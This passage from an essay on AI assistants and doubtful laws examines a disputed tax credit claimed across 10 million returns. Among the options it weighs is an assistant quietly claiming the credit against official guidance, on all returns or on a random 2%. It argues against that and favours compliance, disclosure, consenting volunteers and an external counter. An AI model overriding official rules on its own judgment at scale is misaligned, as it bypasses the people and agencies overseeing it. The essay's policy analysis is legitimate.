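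This design causes no violations, but if the agency is wrong, customers go without $5 billion a year. It also produces a ruling only if somebody sues. If one customer in a million sued, the ten lawsuits would have a 40% chance of producing a ruling. If one in 100,000 did, the chance would be 99%. Both rates may be too high for a dispute over $500, especially if customers see so many notices about doubtful provisions that they stop reading them.

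### Claim and disclose

American tax law has a procedure for taxpayers who disagree with the IRS. A taxpayer who claims a credit and loses the dispute repays it with interest. Whether she also owes a penalty can depend on how good her legal argument was and whether she disclosed it.

A taxpayer starts by weighing the authorities, such as statutes, regulations and court decisions. Her position has "substantial authority" if the support for it is substantial compared with the support against it. It has a "reasonable basis" if the support is weaker than that but still makes the position more than merely arguable. The regulations give no percentages, but tax practitioners often put substantial authority at roughly a 40% chance of winning and a reasonable basis at roughly 20%, so she can meet both standards and still expect to lose.

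She can then disclose the position on Form 8275, which identifies the disputed item and its amount and explains her argument. If she is challenging a formal regulation, she uses a separate version, Form 8275-R. The accuracy penalty is 20% of the tax she underpaid. For a substantial understatement of tax, it generally works like this:

| Strength of the argument | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
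|---|---|---|
| Less than a reasonable basis | Penalty | Penalty |
| Reasonable basis only | Penalty | No penalty |
| Substantial authority | No penalty | No penalty |

An individual's understatement of tax is usually substantial only if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax, so a $500 credit wouldn't qualify by itself. But the same 20% penalty, here $100, can apply to a taxpayer who disregards published IRS rules. Disclosing a position that has a reasonable basis generally protects her in that case too.

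A well-reasoned reading of the statute can sometimes amount to substantial authority even if no court has ruled. The number of people or models that share the reading doesn't count, and neither does the chance of escaping an audit. An assistant that applied the standard properly would therefore ignore that the agency could examine only 2% of its claims.

The procedure works well for a single taxpayer with an unusual argument, because the form draws attention to her return. If 10 million returns carried the form and officials spent ten minutes on each, they would need about 1.7 million hours, a year's work for more than 800 people. They could avoid most of that work by reading one form and having a computer sort the identical ones.

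But sorting wouldn't settle the disputes. Before the IRS can collect the disputed $500, it normally has to send a notice that the taxpayer can challenge in the US Tax Court within 90 days. If 1% of the customers did so, the court would receive 100,000 petitions, several times as many as it usually gets in a year. It could decide a few and put the rest on hold, but it would still have to register them all.

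Disclosure also increases the incentive to claim by removing the $100 penalty. A claim then costs the taxpayer only interest, even if the agency examines every return. A government can afford to offer those terms when few people write out a legal argument, but an assistant could write one for every customer.

The developer has its own reason to disclose. A paid preparer who takes a position without substantial authority can owe a penalty of at least $1,000 per return, unless the position had a reasonable basis and the return disclosed it. If a court treated the developer as the preparer of all 10 million returns, the penalties would total at least $10 billion. Disclosure could remove that risk, while the treasury could still recover up to $5 billion from customers.

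A legislature could keep the openness and remove most of the treasury's risk by letting the agency hold the disputed money until a court ruled. The company could file one full explanation and put a short code on each return. Customers would claim the credit but not receive it before the ruling, which is close to what American taxpayers can already do by claiming a refund.

### Let a few customers bring the case

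Suppose the assistant leaves the credit off every return but asks customers whether they want to help test the agency's guidance. Each volunteer pays the tax the agency says she owes, then files a refund claim for $500. If the IRS denies the claim or doesn't answer within six months, she can sue in federal court. The test requires no violation because she has followed the official reading throughout.

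She could instead claim the credit on her return, wait for the IRS to reject it and go to the Tax Court without paying first. She should avoid the court's simplified procedure for disputes of up to $50,000, because its decisions set no precedent and neither side can appeal them. For many non-tax laws, a person facing a real threat of enforcement can seek a declaratory judgment, which is a ruling on her rights before she breaks the law.

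The best number of claims in the earlier calculation was 135. If 135 volunteers claimed on their returns and lost, the company could cover all their repayments and fines for $81,000. It could also recruit people in different circumstances, such as the nurse and the welder, and bring their cases in different regions, so that courts saw more than one kind of claim.

Consent matters here because the volunteers face publicity and years of delay as well as the financial risk. A box that customers tick while hurrying to finish their taxes isn't enough. The company should explain the agency's position, name the lawyers and let volunteers withdraw, even if that means losing a promising case.

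Everyone else has to wait, and a lawsuit can outlast the three years that taxpayers generally have to ask for a refund. The IRS accepts "protective" claims, which preserve a taxpayer's right to a refund while the courts decide a question. The assistant could prepare one for each customer. Ten million of these would burden the agency, but it would pay no refunds on them unless the taxpayers won.

The agency could still try to avoid a ruling by paying all 135 volunteers. But each payment settles only one person's claim, so the company could recruit more volunteers and publish what happened. The agency would have trouble defending its guidance in public if it kept paying people who asked while refusing the credit to everyone else.

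### Dissent by lottery

The developer could also claim the credit on a random 2% of returns. That would produce 200,000 claims, as many as the agency can examine in a year, and it wouldn't depend on anyone volunteering.

The best-developed case for randomising decisions of this kind concerns scarce goods. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. If two patients are alike in every relevant way and there is one kidney, each has a claim to it. Giving it to one of them by a fixed rule overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery at least gives her a chance. Broome thought that a slightly weaker claim should still earn some chance, so Jain and colleagues propose lotteries weighted by the strength of each claim:

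Chance of selection in a round = person's claim / total of the remaining claims

Suppose 1 million of the 10 million customers had claims twice as strong as everyone else's, perhaps because they would have lost their jobs without the training. With 200,000 places, each of those customers would have about a 3.6% chance of selection, compared with about 1.8% for each of the others.

But the tax credit isn't scarce in the way a kidney is. If the taxpayers' reading is correct, the statute entitles all 10 million of them to $500, and a lottery leaves 9.8 million without it. If the agency is right, none of them is entitled to anything. Broome distinguished claims, which people can weigh against one another, from rights, which directly determine what others must do. A tax credit that a statute grants to every qualifying person is a right in this sense.

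If the legal system can absorb only a limited amount of dissent, places in the test will be limited, and a lottery is a fair way to fill them when too many people volunteer. With 200,000 volunteers for 135 places, each would have about one chance in 1,500. Those not chosen would lose little if a favourable ruling later entitled them to refunds.

Jain and colleagues also argue that uncertainty in predictions is a reason to randomise. A decision-maker who follows a fixed rule keeps making the same mistakes about the same people, and other decision-makers using that rule will repeat them. This argument applies less well to a doubtful statute, because the uncertainty is about one legal question that all the returns share.

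Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the taxpayers are right and considers a wrongly claimed credit as bad as a wrongly omitted one. If its model claims the credit on all 10 million returns, there is a 40% chance that every claim is wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is 4 million. If the model claims it on a random 60% of returns, it makes 4 million mistakes when the taxpayers are right and 6 million when they are wrong, for an average of 4.8 million. The lottery avoids the worst outcome but makes more mistakes on average, so it is worthwhile only if the harm grows faster than the number of mistakes.

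Obeying a law on 98 returns and disobeying it on two may seem unprincipled when the returns are alike. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin objected to what he called "checkerboard" laws, such as a ban on abortion only for women born in even years. Such a law treats people differently without any principle that could justify it, even if each side of a dispute would prefer it to losing outright. The same objection would apply to a permanent 2% lottery for the tax credit.

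A temporary lottery is easier to defend. The developer can sincerely believe that the agency is wrong about every return and still limit how often it acts on that belief, much as the minorities in Rawls's alliance would hold back so that others could also protest. The draw determines only who takes part, and everyone gets the same treatment once a court has ruled. This defence holds only if the developer seeks a ruling and doesn't just collect refunds for the selected 2% every year. Selected customers should also be able to refuse, since they would face the agency's penalty.

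Lotteries are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each new conversation triggered a new draw, a taxpayer who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one claim. Each instance might treat her request as new, so the developer would have to use ordinary software to make the draw and tie the result to the taxpayer.

### Different models and informed choices

A company could try to recover the variety in how human preparers read the law by sending returns to several models. This would help most where one shared reading excludes people. Jain and colleagues measure the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people who get a negative result from every decision-maker. If ten letting agents each independently rejected half of all applicants with irregular incomes, all ten would reject only about one such applicant in 1,000. If the agents shared one model that always gave an applicant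 the same answer, all ten would reject half of them.

Jain and colleagues note that more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, used the same vendor's hiring tools. They warn that a shared vendor can produce correlated decisions even when each employer has a customised version. Buying from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either, because models from separate developers often share errors. Most of those in the Thai examination study interpreted a gap in the rules the same way.

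The company could test the models first and pick five that disagreed, knowing that three would claim the credit. If it then sent each model the same number of returns, it would in effect be deciding to make 6 million claims. The mixture would look like a range of independent opinions, even though the company had set the proportions.

Asking the customers avoids that problem only if the company doesn't steer them. Suppose 90% of 10 million customers keep whichever option the assistant preselects. There will be 9 million claims if it preselects claiming the credit and 1 million if it preselects not claiming it, even though the customers and the information are the same. Similarly, far more workers save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically.

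The assistant could require a choice and preselect nothing, but an honest explanation may still lead most people to the same choice. The agency could examine so few of 10 million claims that customers who cared only about money would do better to claim, and many would claim without forming any view of the statute. Their noncompliance would still have a common cause, and much of it would no longer be principled. Informed choice therefore protects customers who have their own view, but it can't be relied on to keep total noncompliance down.

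### Who counts the violations?

Suppose the developer trained its model to claim the credit on a random 2% of returns. Each instance could follow that rule without knowing about the others. But if the number of customers doubled, the instances would make 400,000 claims, well above the 240,000 at which claiming became profitable. Every instance would have applied the rule correctly, and none could have detected the problem from its own customer's return.

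OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows a user's whole situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. Better legal reasoning doesn't tell an instance how many others are acting on the same reading. An instance could be right about the statute and right that one more claim would do no harm, while 10 million instances reached the same conclusion at once.

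To enforce a limit, the developer needs a counter outside the model. Before claiming the credit, an instance would request one of a fixed number of permits from the counter. The counter would record the taxpayer, so she couldn't get a second permit by starting again, and would refuse all requests once the permits ran out. If the counter failed to respond, the instance would leave the credit off. Kolt and colleagues list the level of assurance, from probabilistic specifications to formal guarantees, among the choices in aligning AI with law. Training can make a model likely to respect a limit, but a filing system that rejects any claim without a permit comes much closer to guaranteeing it.

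One company's counter doesn't include its competitors' claims, so if two companies each allowed 200,000, each would stay within the agency's capacity but together they would pass the tipping point. To prevent this, a regulator would have to divide a single limit between them, or require a standard code on disputed returns and publish a running total. If the agency issued permits for claims it considered mistaken, it would in effect be running a pilot programme, and the claims would no longer be noncompliance. That might be a sensible way to test a rule, but the agency would have to agree to it.

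Developers cannot require a permit for models with openly available weights, because users can run a copy without connecting it to the counter. The agency could still count claims as returns arrive and withhold payment once the number of claims passes the limit.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec says

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment where their instructions are silent, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

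Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the new version's top-level rules, which developers and users can't override, place more emphasis than the old ones on not "violating applicable laws". That phrase leaves room for argument about a doubtful law. An agency's disputed guidance may not be law, and American tax law lets a taxpayer disclose a position that has only a reasonable basis. A model that helped her do so arguably wouldn't be violating any law.

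The new Spec is more definite about the model's own judgment. A passage Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants or what a future society should choose. The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has made. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should support human correction, flag its disagreements and not get around restrictions by delegating the work. These instructions are a much better fit for an assistant that complies and reports than for one that quietly claims the credit.

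They also leave room for volunteers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. A taxpayer who asked for help with a refund suit would be directing the work herself. OpenAI's Model Spec from the previous year (2025) barred models from acting as enforcers of laws or morality and gave whistleblowing as an example. A model following that rule would explain the dispute to its user and leave it to a person to make any report to the tax agency.

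OpenAI's explanation from March 2026, written before the latest changes, gives a reason for this restraint. The company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. OpenAI argues that if it trained them to obey or disobey instructions according to its own view of what was good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. The same concern applies to a developer that decides what a doubtful statute means for 10 million taxpayers. OpenAI also values detailed guidance for reducing variation in how models handle similar requests, so the company is unlikely to welcome variation as a safeguard.

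The Spec is a target that training doesn't always achieve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A regulator would therefore need to test how the models handle doubtful laws, even if the published rules are reassuring.

### Choosing a design

An instance in the middle of a task usually can't find out how many others are acting or whether a lawsuit is under way. The developer should therefore choose the design for each kind of doubtful law before deployment, by working through these questions in order:

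1. **Could people undo the act if a court rejected the model's reading?** If not, every instance should follow the official reading while the developer reports its disagreement. Hospitals would keep asking for consent before sharing medical records. If obeying would itself cause serious, irreversible harm, the instance should stop and refer the decision to an accountable person.
2. **Would the act harm people who hadn't agreed to take part?** If so, the instances should comply unless the harm is slight and the developer can fully compensate for it.
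3. **Is there a realistic way to get a ruling?** If not, a violation can't serve as a test, and the developer should take its argument to the agency or the legislature.
4. **Can someone get the ruling while obeying the official reading?** Then the developer should use that route. For the tax credit, a few customers would sue for refunds while the assistant left the credit off every return.
5. **If only a violation will do, how few are enough?** The developer should recruit that many informed volunteers, disclose what they are doing, cover their penalties and count the violations centrally. For the ban on vehicles in the park, one scooter rider willing to get a ticket might be enough, and the model could send the other 9,999 around the park.
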